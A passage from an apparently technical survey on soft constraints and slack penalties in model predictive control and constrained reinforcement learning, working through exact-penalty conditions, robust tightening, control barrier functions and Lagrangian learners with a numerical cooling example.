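V(s) + λ Σ sᵢ ≥ V(0) + Σ (λ − μᵢ)sᵢ.

If λ is larger than every μᵢ, the right-hand side exceeds V(0) as soon as any slack is positive. The optimal plan therefore has zero slack and matches the plan with hard limits. Turan, Mdoe and Jäschke (2023) give the same condition in *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control*, requiring the penalty weight to exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier. The theorem assumes that the hard-constrained problem has a solution. If it has none, the optimization trades off the violation against the other terms in the objective.

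In the example, let the objective be J = −u, so each extra unit of input lowers J by 1. At x = 0.8 with b = 1, relaxing the limit by one unit would allow one more unit of u, so μ = 1. With a penalty of 1.1 per unit of slack, the controller plans u = 0.2 and no slack. With a penalty of 0.9, each extra unit of input lowers J by 1 and adds 0.9 in penalty, so the controller chooses the largest possible input, u = 1, and plans to exceed the limit by 0.8.

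The engineer can also charge for violations in other ways. Schwan, Lew and Plancher (2026), in *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections*, compare three options:

| Price on slack | Effect on the plan | Condition for exactness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the sum of all slacks | Charges every unit of violation equally | Price above the largest multiplier |
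| Linear, on the largest slack only | Charges only the peak violation | Price above the sum of the multipliers |
| Quadratic | Spreads small violations over many limits | Generally none at a finite price |

A quadratic penalty fails because it barely penalizes small violations. If the penalty in the example is λ₂s² instead of λs, the controller increases the slack until the marginal penalty equals the marginal benefit, at s = 1/(2λ₂). The planned violation is 0.05 with λ₂ = 10 and 0.0005 with λ₂ = 1,000, but it never reaches zero for any finite λ₂. Wu and Braatz (2024) therefore note that the quadratic penalty weight would have to be infinite to recover the hard-constrained plan.

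A lemma in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) shows the same kind of violation for a softened input limit. The controller's objective gives equal weight to the squared distance from the preferred input and the squared slack, so half of the excess remains. If the preferred input is 3 and the limit is 1, the controller applies 2. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) points out that the same quadratic weight can lead to different amounts of violation in different weather and buildings.

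Zeilinger and colleagues therefore keep a linear term for exactness and add a quadratic one to tune how the controller handles violations it cannot avoid.

Schwan and colleagues explain that the standard slack formulation also adds decision variables to the optimization, and that a single slack for the peak violation links all steps of the plan, which can destroy the structure that makes MPC problems fast to solve. Some solvers avoid most of the extra computation by eliminating the slack variables internally.

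### Zero slack and real violations

The theorem compares two plans that use the same model, so its guarantee does not cover errors in that model. With the guess b = 1 and any penalty weight above 1, the controller applies u = 0.2 at x = 0.8, just as the nominal controller did, and the plant can reach 1.03.

A better model does not help here. With the correct b = 0.9, relaxing the limit by one unit allows 1/0.9 more units of input. The penalty is therefore exact for any weight above 1.11, and the controller plans u = 0.2/0.9 = 0.222. The next state is 1 + w, so every positive disturbance causes a violation. If all disturbances are equally likely, the limit is violated half the time, compared with 30% for the wrong guess of b, which overstated the effect of the input and accidentally left a small margin. Raising the penalty weight further changes nothing in either case, because the planned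 slack is already zero. *GP--RL--MPC* likewise warns that soft constraints on nominal predictions do not guarantee that a disturbed plant stays within its limits.

The controller becomes safe if the engineer first tightens the limit as in robust MPC and then softens it. At x = 0.8 the softened form of the robust condition is

0.8 + 1.2u + 0.05 ≤ 1 + s.

Relaxing this limit by one unit allows 1/1.2 more units of input, so a penalty of 0.84 per unit of slack is high enough. The controller then applies u = 0.125, the same input as robust MPC with hard limits. The tightening provides the protection, and the slack matters only if the tightened problem has no solution. For linear plants, Zeilinger and colleagues likewise propose using a robust design for disturbances up to a chosen size and slack for larger ones.

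A similar distinction applies to probabilistic guarantees. The controller in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses sampled scenarios to plan and has a guarantee that its constraints hold with a stated probability. This guarantee still holds when the constraints are softened, but if the slack is positive, the guarantee covers only the widened limits and not the original ones.

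### A price that works in every state

The threshold for the slack penalty can change with the plant's state. At x = 1, the largest safe input is u = −0.0625, with b = 0.8 as the worst case. Relaxing the tightened limit by one unit reduces the cooling needed by 1/0.8 = 1.25 units, so the penalty per unit of slack must exceed 1.25. A penalty of 0.9, which was high enough at x = 0.8, is now too low, so the controller plans u = 0 with a slack of 0.05, and half of all disturbances push the plant over the limit.

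The engineer therefore needs a penalty weight larger than the multipliers for every state the plant may reach. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) study how the relaxed problem relates to the original in explicit MPC, which solves the planning problem beforehand as a function of the state. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows by an example that a large linear penalty term can itself do harm, so simply choosing an enormous weight is risky.

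If learning changes the objective, a slack penalty that was exact may no longer be. In the example, if a learner triples the reward for input, so that J = −3u, every threshold also triples. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) addresses this for simulated vehicles whose planning costs come from a neural network. The network can change the weights of the cost terms at each step of the plan, but the weights must sum to one. This keeps the multipliers bounded, so that in practice a fixed slack penalty stays above them. A further weight scales the tracking cost and the slack penalty together, so the network can emphasize some steps over others without reducing the penalty relative to the tracking cost.

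### Bringing the plant back

If the plant has already left its limits, the controller should bring it back. An exact penalty alone does not ensure this, even with a perfect model. The usual stability proof for MPC extends the remaining plan by one step of the terminal controller, as the proof of recursive feasibility does, and shows that the cost falls. Zeilinger and colleagues identify two ways this argument fails if the engineer softens the terminal constraint completely. The plan may end where the terminal controller would need more input than the actuators can deliver. It may also end where the actuators can deliver the input but the state is outside its limits, so the added step incurs new slack penalties and the total cost may rise.

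Their remedy for linear plants is a larger terminal set, in which the terminal controller must respect the input limits but may exceed the state limits. They also add a common slack s_c to each step's own slack sₖ, and s_c covers any state-limit violation inside this set. When the controller moves forward one step, the penalty on s₀ + s_c drops out of the cost, and the appended step adds a penalty only on s_c. The total slack penalty therefore cannot rise, and the rest of the cost falls as in ordinary MPC.

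Zeilinger and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, the plant converges to its target from every state in which the softened problem has a solution. With bounded disturbances, the plant's eventual distance from the target has a bound that depends on the size of the disturbances, provided that the plant starts in a suitable smaller region. The plant can therefore recover from states where hard-constrained MPC has no solution. However, the proof requires known plant matrices, and the controller does not update them.

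Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, argue that a controller designed to converge to a target may stay outside its limits for longer in order to approach that target. A learning controller may also have no fixed target. They therefore prove convergence to a set of safe states instead. Their method extends a predictive safety filter, which checks a learner's proposed input by planning a backup trajectory into a terminal set.

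The extended filter solves two problems at every step:

1. It finds the smallest total slack with which the plant can follow a backup plan. The terminal slack has its own weight in this total.
2. It fixes those slack values and finds the input closest to the learner's proposal that needs no more slack.

With ordinary soft limits, this procedure may never bring the plant back within them. If the plan contains a violation several steps ahead, then one step later that violation is one step closer but just as large. The remaining plan therefore shows only that the total slack need not grow.

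Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits a little more with each step of the plan. Suppose the tightening in the example is 0.01 per step and the plan reaches x = 1.05 three steps ahead. The limit for that step is 0.97, so the slack is 0.08. One step later, the same state is two steps ahead, so its limit is 0.98 and the slack falls to 0.07. The total slack must therefore fall over time, even if the planned states stay the same. This tightening has a different purpose from the one in robust MPC, since its size need not reflect any uncertainty about the plant.

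The plan may also be too short to reach the terminal set. The filter handles this case with a control barrier function that is zero or negative inside the terminal set. Elsewhere in a surrounding region, some permitted input can always reduce the function. Extending the plan by one step reduces the function but may add an ordinary constraint violation, so the weight on the terminal slack must be large enough for the reduction to outweigh the added violation. Under these conditions, the smallest weighted total of the slacks is itself a control barrier function, and it works in a region at least as large as the original region. Wabersich and Zeilinger call it a predictive control barrier function.

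The weak-cooling example illustrates the result. Suppose b is known to be exactly 0.9, there is no disturbance, and the plan has three steps. The terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.9, with the barrier function |x| − 0.9. If the plant starts at 1.2, the strongest cooling takes it to 1.155 and then 1.11. The ordinary slacks are 0.2, 0.165 and 0.13, which add up to 0.495. One step later they add up to 0.36, and after five steps the plant is back within its limits, at 0.975. The learner has no influence during the return because any weaker cooling would need more slack.

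The theorem assumes an exact model and guarantees a return only if no further disturbances occur. A disturbance that raises the state by 0.05 at every step exceeds the strongest cooling, which removes only 0.045, so the state rises by 0.005 per step even though the planning problem has a solution each time. Even without disturbances, the theorem does not limit how long the return takes. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated an unstable linear plant and a car that had left its lane limits, starting from the edge of the region the theorem covers, and every trajectory returned.

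*A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (2025) extends the method to plants with disturbances. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) reduces the computation by approximating the predictive barrier function with a neural network, which is possible because the function is continuous.

### Slack in a learned cost

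A learned function can also replace most of the planning. In *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) train neural networks to predict the optimal cost of a softened MPC problem from a given state. The controller then looks only one step ahead and chooses the input that minimises the immediate cost plus the predicted cost of the next state. With hard constraints, the optimal cost may not indicate that a state is close to a violation, but in the softened problem such a state has a high cost.

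Their proof of constraint satisfaction combines the price with a tightening. The plan treats each limit of 1 as a limit of 1 − η, so any state outside the real limits exceeds the tightened ones by more than η and costs more than ηρ, where ρ is the price of slack. The controller therefore stays within the real limits if it never lets the cost rise that high. Let V_max bound the optimal cost over the permitted starting states, and let ε be the largest error of the learned cost. The condition is

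ηρ ≥ V_max + 4ε.

The term 4ε is needed because errors in the learned cost can distort both the controller's choice of input and its evaluation of the resulting state.

Chatzikiriakos and colleagues apply this to a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring, with η = 0.3 and ρ = 1,000. The left-hand side is 300 and V_max is 154, so ε may be at most 36.5. Another assumption, about states between the tightened and the real limits, lowers the permitted error to about 0.25. They trained the networks on 729 states and found an error of about 0.0011 on 1,000 random test states. This is far below 0.25, but the theorem requires a bound for every state, and a random sample cannot rule out a larger error elsewhere. Choosing an input took about a millisecond on an ordinary laptop.

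A tightening of 0.3 makes the controller treat the outer 30% of the permitted range as a violation. A higher slack penalty would allow a smaller margin. With ρ = 10,000, η = 0.016 would satisfy the cost condition taken alone. But the cost would then rise more steeply at the edge, making it harder to learn accurately. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues reduce this difficulty by training one network for the ordinary cost and another for the slack penalties.

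Turan and colleagues also learn the two parts separately, but without a margin for approximation errors. In one of their simulations, the controller briefly exceeded a state limit because the learned cost was inaccurate near the edge of the permitted region.

The guarantee of Chatzikiriakos and colleagues applies to plants that start where the tightened problem has a solution with zero slack. If the plant is already outside its limits, only their stability theorem applies. It shows that, as long as the softened problem remains solvable, the state settles near the target, at a distance that depends on the errors in the learned cost. Both theorems assume an exact model, so the margin covers errors in the learned cost but not errors in b or unexpected disturbances.

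*Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a similar formulation because soft constraints also provide training data from states outside the limits and more data near the edge. A hard-constrained problem has no solution in many states outside the limits, so a network would have no examples of how to return from them.

### Which limit to relax first

When no plan can satisfy every limit, the penalties on the slack variables determine which limits the controller relaxes. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by exceeding its comfort limit on braking or its limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If one extra unit of braking saves three units of jerk, linear penalties protect the braking limit only if its weight is more than three times the weight on jerk. This trade-off depends on speed and distance, so weights that enforce the intended priority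 in one situation may reverse it in another. With quadratic penalties, the controller usually relaxes both limits at once.

Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, specify the order separately. They divide the limits into hard ones, such as avoiding a collision, and adjustable ones, such as those on braking. The engineer ranks the combinations of adjustable limits that the controller may relax. When an unexpected change makes the usual problem unsolvable, the controller uses this ranking to choose among the combinations that restore a solution. It computes the slack needed, then plans the motion within the relaxed limits. Quan and colleagues train neural networks to predict which combinations will work and how much slack they need, because they think that solving a sequence of optimization problems, as Kerrigan and Maciejowski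 had proposed for enforcing priorities, may be too slow on a moving vehicle.

In their simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk and the pedestrian's position suddenly changes by one meter after 2.5 seconds. Relaxing only the limit on changes in acceleration is not enough, so the controller also relaxes the braking limit. At about 3.6 seconds, relaxing the first limit alone becomes enough, and the controller restores the normal braking limit. The car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. Ordinary softened MPC gives a comparable result with one pair of weights, but with another pair it mainly relaxes the braking limit. Quan and colleagues conclude that tuning the weights cannot guarantee a strict order.

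They prove that the car always satisfies the hard limits and never relaxes the adjustable ones by more than a preset amount. The proof assumes an exact linear model of the car, a solvable initial problem, a bound on the networks' errors and a reachable safe state, here a full stop. It covers surprises in the environment, such as a pedestrian who steps forward, but not errors in the car's own parameters. The brakes must also be able to deliver the additional deceleration, and the surprise must stay below a bound that depends on how far the engineer allows the limits to relax. If the pedestrian moves further than this bound allows, the algorithm reports a failure and exits, which leaves the car without a planned input.

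## Proofs for penalties in the learning objective

A predictive controller penalizes the slack in its plan, so it can miss violations if its model is wrong. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, the penalty applies to violations that occur on the real plant, so a wrong guess of b cannot make a violation go unpenalized. However, the penalty comes only after the violation. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes most penalty methods for this, because they give the policy no incentive to stay within its limits beforehand. Most proofs about penalties therefore concern the policy at the end of learning, and few limit the violations during learning.

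### Two ways to charge for a violation

Suppose the plant in the example is at x = 0.8 again, with b = 0.9, the objective J = −u and all disturbances between −0.05 and 0.05 equally likely. Inputs up to 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 never cause a violation. Above that, the probability of a violation is P = 9u − 1.5, which reaches 1 at u = 0.278.

The designer could charge ρ for each unit of overshoot. Extra input adds to the overshoot only when the plant exceeds the limit, so one more unit of input raises the expected charge by 0.9ρP and lowers J by 1. At the optimum the two are equal, which gives

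P = 1/(0.9ρ) = 1.11/ρ.

The learner therefore still violates the limit at any finite penalty weight, for the same reason as with a quadratic penalty on slack. The expected overshoot is 0.05P², so a very small risk adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The penalty can instead be a fixed amount C for each violation, whatever its size. Just above the largest safe input, u = 0.167, the expected penalty rises by 9C per unit of input, so any C above 0.11 makes a slightly unsafe input worse than the largest safe one. A very unsafe input may still be better, because beyond u = 0.278 the plant violates the limit every time and the expected penalty stops growing. At u = 1 the total is −1 + C, compared with −0.167 at the largest safe input, so C must exceed 0.83 to make the safe input better.

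| Charge | Optimal input | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per unit of overshoot | 0.179 | 11% |
| 100 per unit of overshoot | 0.168 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 per violation | 1 | 100% |
| 1 per violation | 0.167 | 0 |

With a high enough fixed penalty, the optimum is the input that robust MPC would allow if b were known exactly. This input is a third larger than the 0.125 that robust MPC allows for the range [0.8, 1.2], so in this case the penalty removes the conservatism without any violations.

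This depends on the distribution of the disturbance. If large disturbances are rarer, with a triangular density that falls to zero at ±0.05, an input slightly above 0.167 rarely causes a violation. A penalty of 1 then leaves a violation probability of 0.15%, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

All these figures describe the optimum, and a learner without a model has to violate the limit to find it. At u = 0.2, which is clearly unsafe, the learner still has a 17% chance of making five attempts without a violation. At the optimum for ρ = 100, a violation occurs only about once in 90 attempts, so the learner needs many attempts to estimate the expected penalty accurately.

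### When a finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough to ensure safety for a broad class of plants without disturbances. The paper defines a failure set, which the plant must never enter, and a viability kernel, which contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A car that can no longer stop in time is outside the kernel even before it crashes. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that a plant outside the kernel fails within T_f steps, whatever the controller does.

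The controller maximises the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ < 1. The designer subtracts a penalty p when the plant fails. A policy that stays inside the kernel never incurs this penalty, so its value does not depend on p. A policy that leaves the kernel fails within T_f steps and loses at least pγ^T_f, while the rewards it can collect before failing are bounded. A large enough p therefore makes leaving the kernel worse than staying, whichever state in the kernel the plant starts from. Every optimal policy of the penalised problem is then safe and performs at least as well as any other safe policy, and this remains true for any larger p.

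For discrete time steps, Massiani and colleagues show that any penalty above

p* = γ^(−T_f) · [R_out · (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min]

is high enough. Here R_out is the highest reward for one step outside the kernel, R_leave is the highest reward for an input that takes the plant out of the kernel or keeps it outside, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an input that keeps it inside. V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel.

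A designer can rarely evaluate this formula. The kernel's boundary depends on the plant's equations, which a model-free learner does not have, and V_min comes from solving the constrained problem that the penalty was meant to replace. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the smallest sufficient penalty.

The factor γ^(−T_f) makes a high penalty necessary because it grows exponentially with the time to failure. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 194 if failure can take 50 steps and about 38,000 if it can take 100. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this in continuous time with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it +1 per unit of time while it falls off the near end. It receives the penalty when it hits the ground. With their values for the robot's speed and the shelf's length, and a discount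 of e^(−t), the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 39 if it takes three. A longer fall delays the penalty, so discounting reduces it more.

The practical advice is to penalize the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which here is going over the edge. A more far-sighted robot can need a larger penalty. If the discount is e^(−t/10) and the fall takes one unit of time, the threshold is 5.4 instead of 4.4, because the robot gives more weight to the cost of driving to the far end.

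The other influence is the reward for the task itself. Massiani and colleagues compute the required penalty for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range:

- If the satellite receives a reward of 1 only at its target orbit, any positive penalty is enough.
- If it receives the reward whenever it is near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty must be about 111. Some rewarded states are then outside the kernel.
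- If it instead pays for high speeds and for thrust, the penalty must be about 136, because some safe trajectories now look expensive.

The satellite and its failure set are the same in all three cases. A penalty that was high enough for one version of the task may therefore be far too low after the designer adjusts the reward to speed up learning.

Massiani and colleagues warn that using an enormous penalty to avoid the problem can lead to poor exploration and numerical difficulties. Their proof also does not cover neural networks. It treats the values inside and outside the kernel as independent, but a network represents both with the same weights, so a large penalty outside the kernel can distort the values inside it. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*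 (2026) warns that a learned policy may violate its constraints, especially in situations unlike its training data.

Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to plants with disturbances if the kernel contains only states from which the controller can withstand every disturbance. The triangular distribution shows that this also requires assuming that the risk of failure grows at least in proportion to what the learner gains by taking that risk.

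Randomness in the policy causes a similar problem. Soft actor-critic, a widely used RL algorithm, adds a reward for choosing inputs randomly. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty is then exact, because the optimal policy gives every input some probability. Suppose a state has one safe and one unsafe input, and the value of the unsafe one is 5 lower after the penalty. If the weight on randomness is 1, the policy still chooses the unsafe input with a probability of 0.67%. Over 100 such choices, the chance of at least one unsafe input is 49%. A higher penalty can push the probability below any chosen level, and above a finite threshold the most likely input in each state is safe. The engineer can therefore remove the remaining risk after training by always applying the most likely input, but during training the learner needs the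 randomness to explore.

### Limits on an expected total

A designer who accepts some violations can set a limit on them instead of a price. The constrained Markov decision process introduced earlier often has a discounted form, in which a policy π must satisfy

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where cₜ is the cost of violations at step t. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this formulation to its similarity to the ordinary RL objective. A learner can estimate J_c with the methods it already uses for performance.

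Very different policies can satisfy such a constraint. Suppose c is 1 at every step with a violation and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99 and d = 1. A policy that violates the limits at 1% of all steps satisfies the constraint. A policy that stays within the limits for 459 steps and violates them at every later step also satisfies it, because discounting reduces the weight of those later violations.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes how to express a limit that must hold at every step in this framework. Any violation incurs a heavy penalty and moves the plant into a failure state that it cannot leave. *Safe Value Functions* addresses this problem, which corresponds to d = 0.

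### How a Lagrangian learner sets the price

For a positive d, the designer usually does not know which price leads to the permitted amount of violation. A Lagrangian learner therefore alternates between adjusting the policy to lower the ordinary cost plus λJ_c and updating the price λ, the multiplier of the constraint:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the estimated total is above the limit and falls while it is below.

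Suppose each run in the example consists of one step from x = 0.8, and the designer permits a violation in 5% of runs. The learner starts with λ = 0, uses η = 0.1 and finds the best policy for each value of λ. While λ is below 0.83, the best input is u = 1, which violates the limit every time, so λ rises by 0.095 per update. After nine updates λ reaches 0.855, and the best input drops to 0.167. The violations stop, and λ falls by 0.005 per update until it is below 0.83 again. From then on, the learner repeats a cycle of 20 updates in which one policy always violates the limit and the other 19 never do.

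The violation probability averages exactly 5% over this cycle, but no single policy in it has that probability. Setting λ to exactly 0.833 would not help, because the inputs 0.167 and 1 would then have the same total cost and the objective would favor neither. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues show this with a plant that has one safe and one unsafe input. At the correct penalty, every policy is optimal, from one that never fails to one that always does. They conclude that a penalty alone is unsuitable when the designer permits some risk.

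If the designer instead limits the expected overshoot to 0.0005, the best input changes gradually with the penalty weight. With a small enough η, the weight then settles at 11.1 rather than oscillating, and the plant violates its limit 10% of the time.

Practical learners adjust the policy and the multiplier gradually, rather than finding the best policy after each change in the multiplier, and this introduces a delay. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how a multiplier that is still low permits unsafe behavior, while one that has grown large makes the policy too cautious. Its method adds a correction while the policy exceeds the limit. The correction grows with the violation, but is weaker where small changes in the controller parameters have a large effect on J_c, because a strong correction there could overshoot. It vanishes once the policy meets the limit, so it does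 not change the solutions of the constrained problem.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The standard theorems for Lagrangian learners apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), using such a mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random. The constraint then holds only on average over the draws, and any single policy may violate it significantly. In the example, one draw in 20 would produce the policy with u = 1.

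More recent theorems cover the final policy, which is what engineers normally deploy. To stop the oscillation, the algorithms add a reward for randomness in the policy and often a term that keeps the penalty weight from growing. Lu, Lin and colleagues prove that their final policy comes within ε of the best performance and exceeds each limit by at most ε. The number of policy updates grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving ε requires about 11 times as many updates.

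A learner that has to explore an unknown plant needs more data. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* for a finite set of states and inputs, but the number of episodes grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε requires 64 times as many. They also assume that some policy meets every limit with a margin ξ. This keeps the correct penalty weight below H/ξ, where H is the episode length, so a task with a small margin may need a very large weight.

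Tran and colleagues point out that such a theorem does not cover the learning process. Many theorems that do cover it bound only the average violation. A stronger criterion sums only the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit, so cautious episodes cannot offset violations.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) bound how far a policy can violate the constraint after each update. Their method estimates how changing the controller parameters would affect performance and safety. It then considers only the changes that should keep a safe policy within its limit, and chooses the one closest to the change that improves performance fastest. If the initial policy is safe, with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of runs per update. The proof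 assumes that each update has at least one permitted change.

The constraint can be a limit on the probability of any violation during a run, which Mestres and colleagues distinguish from a limit on an expected total. The required number of runs per update is then at least

2·ln(4/δ)/ε²,

where ε is the permitted sampling error and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails at one update. With ε = 0.01 and a total failure probability of 5% over 1,000 updates, this comes to about 226,000 runs per update. A further condition can raise the number in proportion to the number of controller parameters. If the designer permits violations in 5% of runs, about 11,000 of the 226,000 may contain one. That is acceptable in a simulator but hardly on a real machine.

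### A bound on the number of unsafe episodes

A learner with a model can obtain a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the number of unsafe learning episodes. In *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020) derive such a bound for a method that combines soft-constrained MPC with a penalty on actual constraint violations.

The engineer supplies the form of the plant's equations and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the plant and the reward. Learning proceeds in episodes of T steps. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one set of parameters from the posterior, which is the prior updated with all the data so far. MPC then plans for the whole episode as if these parameters were correct.

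This posterior sampling produces exploration without added noise. While the posterior is wide, successive draws differ, so the controller's behavior varies and generates informative data. As the data accumulate, the draws concentrate near the true parameters. Each plan uses a single model, so it takes about as much computation as nominal MPC, but the controller does not guard against the other parameter values that the data still allow.

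The planning problem has tightened soft constraints of the form

g(xₖ) ≤ 1 − δₖ + sₖ,

where 1 is the real limit, δₖ > 0 is the tightening and sₖ is the slack. The tightening does not decrease along the plan, so it is smallest at the present step, where it is δ₀. The controller pays a linear and a quadratic price on the slack. The same price enters the evaluation of each episode, but there it applies to the states that the real plant reaches.

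Wabersich and Zeilinger measure learning by regret, the expected reward that an episode loses because the controller uses the sampled parameters instead of the true ones. The reward includes the charge for violations. Let c_R be a bound on the size of the ordinary reward at each step, and let c_δ be a positive number that the engineer chooses. The linear price must be at least

(2T·c_R + c_δ)/δ₀.

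With T = 50, c_R = 1, δ₀ = 0.1 and c_δ = 20, for example, the price must be at least 1,200.

The reason for this price is that an unsafe episode must not be able to hide its violation behind a high ordinary reward. Two controllers can differ in ordinary reward by at most 2c_R per step, or 2T·c_R per episode. A state outside the real limit exceeds the tightened limit by more than δ₀, so it costs more than 2T·c_R + c_δ. Even if the unsafe episode gains as much ordinary reward as possible, its regret is still at least c_δ. If CR(N) is the cumulative regret after N episodes, the number of unsafe episodes therefore satisfies

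N_unsafe ≤ CR(N)/c_δ,

rounded up to a whole number. The proof by Chatzikiriakos and colleagues combines a margin and a price in the same way.

For linear plants with polytopic constraints and suitable linear or quadratic rewards, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the regret grows no faster than C√N, apart from logarithmic factors. The unsafe share then satisfies

N_unsafe/N ≤ C√N/(c_δ·N) = C/(c_δ·√N).

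Halving the bound on the share of unsafe episodes takes four times as many episodes. If C/c_δ = 5, at most 50 of the first 100 episodes are unsafe (50%), and at most 500 of the first 10,000 (5%). The bound allows all of the first 25 to be unsafe. Regret that grows like √N gives a bound on the share that shrinks like 1/√N. Wabersich and Zeilinger state that the share vanishes like 1/N, but this would require regret that stops growing.

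Choosing a larger c_δ helps only up to a point, because it also requires a larger penalty weight. A larger weight makes the penalty more sensitive to errors in the model, which increases the constant C.

The theorem also defines "unsafe" in expectation. In the proof, an episode is unsafe if the expected excess over the tightened limit is larger than δ₀ at some step. Suppose δ₀ = 0.1 in the one-dimensional example, so the tightened limit is 0.9. With u = 0.2, the next state is 0.98 + w and the expected excess is 0.08. This step counts as safe, although the plant exceeds its real limit 30% of the time. The regret is also an average over the prior distribution of plants, so an individual machine may have more unsafe episodes than the bound.

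The assumption that the controller with the true parameters has an expected slack of zero is stricter than it looks. Slack is never negative, so it must be zero in practically every run. Gaussian noise rules that out because it can always push the state past the tightened limit.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method in two simulations, each with 100 experiments. They compared it with MPC that plans with the posterior mean and so does not explore deliberately.

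In the first simulation, 100 cooling units stand in a grid and affect the temperature of their neighbors. The controller has to keep every unit below a maximum temperature with as little energy as possible. The efficiency of the newer units is known. The older units are less efficient on average, but their individual efficiency is uncertain, so trying them can reveal a good one. Bayesian MPC had almost 50% less cumulative regret than the controller it was compared with. Both satisfied the constraints at all times, so the experiment shows a benefit for performance but not for safety.

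In the other simulation, a drone searches for the most informative position in unknown winds. It has to stay above a minimum altitude, within a maximum range and below 30 degrees of pitch and roll. Bayesian MPC violated the constraints more than the comparison controller in the early episodes because it explored. The data from those episodes made later ones safe. Bayesian MPC's cumulative regret leveled off, while the comparison controller's kept growing.

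## Reinforcement learning inside or behind a robust controller

Several designs combine robust MPC with RL. A robust planner enforces the limits, and RL improves performance within them. The learner can be inside the planner, adjusting its parameters, as in the method of Zanon and Gros, or it can propose inputs that a separate planner checks and corrects.

### A planner with adjustable parameters

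Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, estimates two functions. V(x) is the expected discounted cost from state x onwards. Q(x, u) is the same cost if the controller first applies the input u and then follows its policy. Most RL systems represent such functions with neural networks, which are hard to verify. Zanon and Gros instead obtain both functions from a robust MPC problem. Q(x, u) is the lowest planned cost among all plans that begin with u and meet the tightened limits. V(x) is the lowest planned cost when the planner may also choose the first input, and the policy applies the first input of the lowest-cost plan.

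The planner predicts with a linear nominal model and treats everything the model gets wrong as a disturbance. After each step it computes the prediction error

e = x⁺ − (Ax + Bu + b₀),

where b₀ is a constant offset. It plans against every error in a polytope E = {e : Me ≤ m} with a small, fixed number of faces. The controller parameters include M and m, the feedback gain K that shapes the tube, and the weights in the planning cost.

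Unlike the tube of Köhler and colleagues, this set does not separate plant parameters from disturbances, and it is the same for every state and input. This keeps the computation simple but adds conservatism. In the one-dimensional example, the nominal model uses b = 1, so e = (b − 1)u + w. With b anywhere in [0.8, 1.2] and inputs of up to 1, the error can reach ±0.25. At x = 0.8, the condition 0.8 + u + 0.25 ≤ 1 forces the controller to cool with u ≤ −0.05, although the parametric tube allowed u = 0.125. If b is really 0.9, errors stay within ±0.15, and a planner using that range as its set would allow u = 0.05. The rest of the loss arises because the planner applies the same error bound to small inputs, although only large inputs cause errors that big. Correcting the model to b = 0.9 would remove this loss too, because w would be the only remaining error, and would raise the limit to 0.167.

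To improve the controller parameters, the learner computes the temporal-difference error

δ = ℓ(x, u) + γV(x⁺) − Q(x, u)

after each transition. If both functions are right, δ is zero on average, so the learner adjusts the parameters to reduce δ². For this it needs the derivatives of the planned cost, including the effect of E on the tightened limits. These derivatives cost little, because the solver has already factorized the necessary matrix while planning. Recomputing the tightened limits after an update is slower. In the partly optimized Matlab code of Zanon and Gros, it took about twice as long as solving the planning problem.

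A learned cost can compensate for a wrong model. Gros and Zanon had earlier proved that MPC with an inaccurate model can still reproduce the optimal policy exactly if its cost and constraints are flexible enough. For the robust version, the result holds only where the robust planning problem has a solution. Changing the cost cannot make the planner choose an input that the tightened limits exclude, so performance near a limit depends on the shape of E.

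### Updates that keep the data covered

Ordinary Q-learning might reduce δ² by shrinking E until the planner no longer accounts for errors that have already occurred. Zanon and Gros therefore require E to contain every observed error after each update. A machine that takes 100 measurements a second produces 8.64 million transitions a day, each of which would add a constraint to the update.

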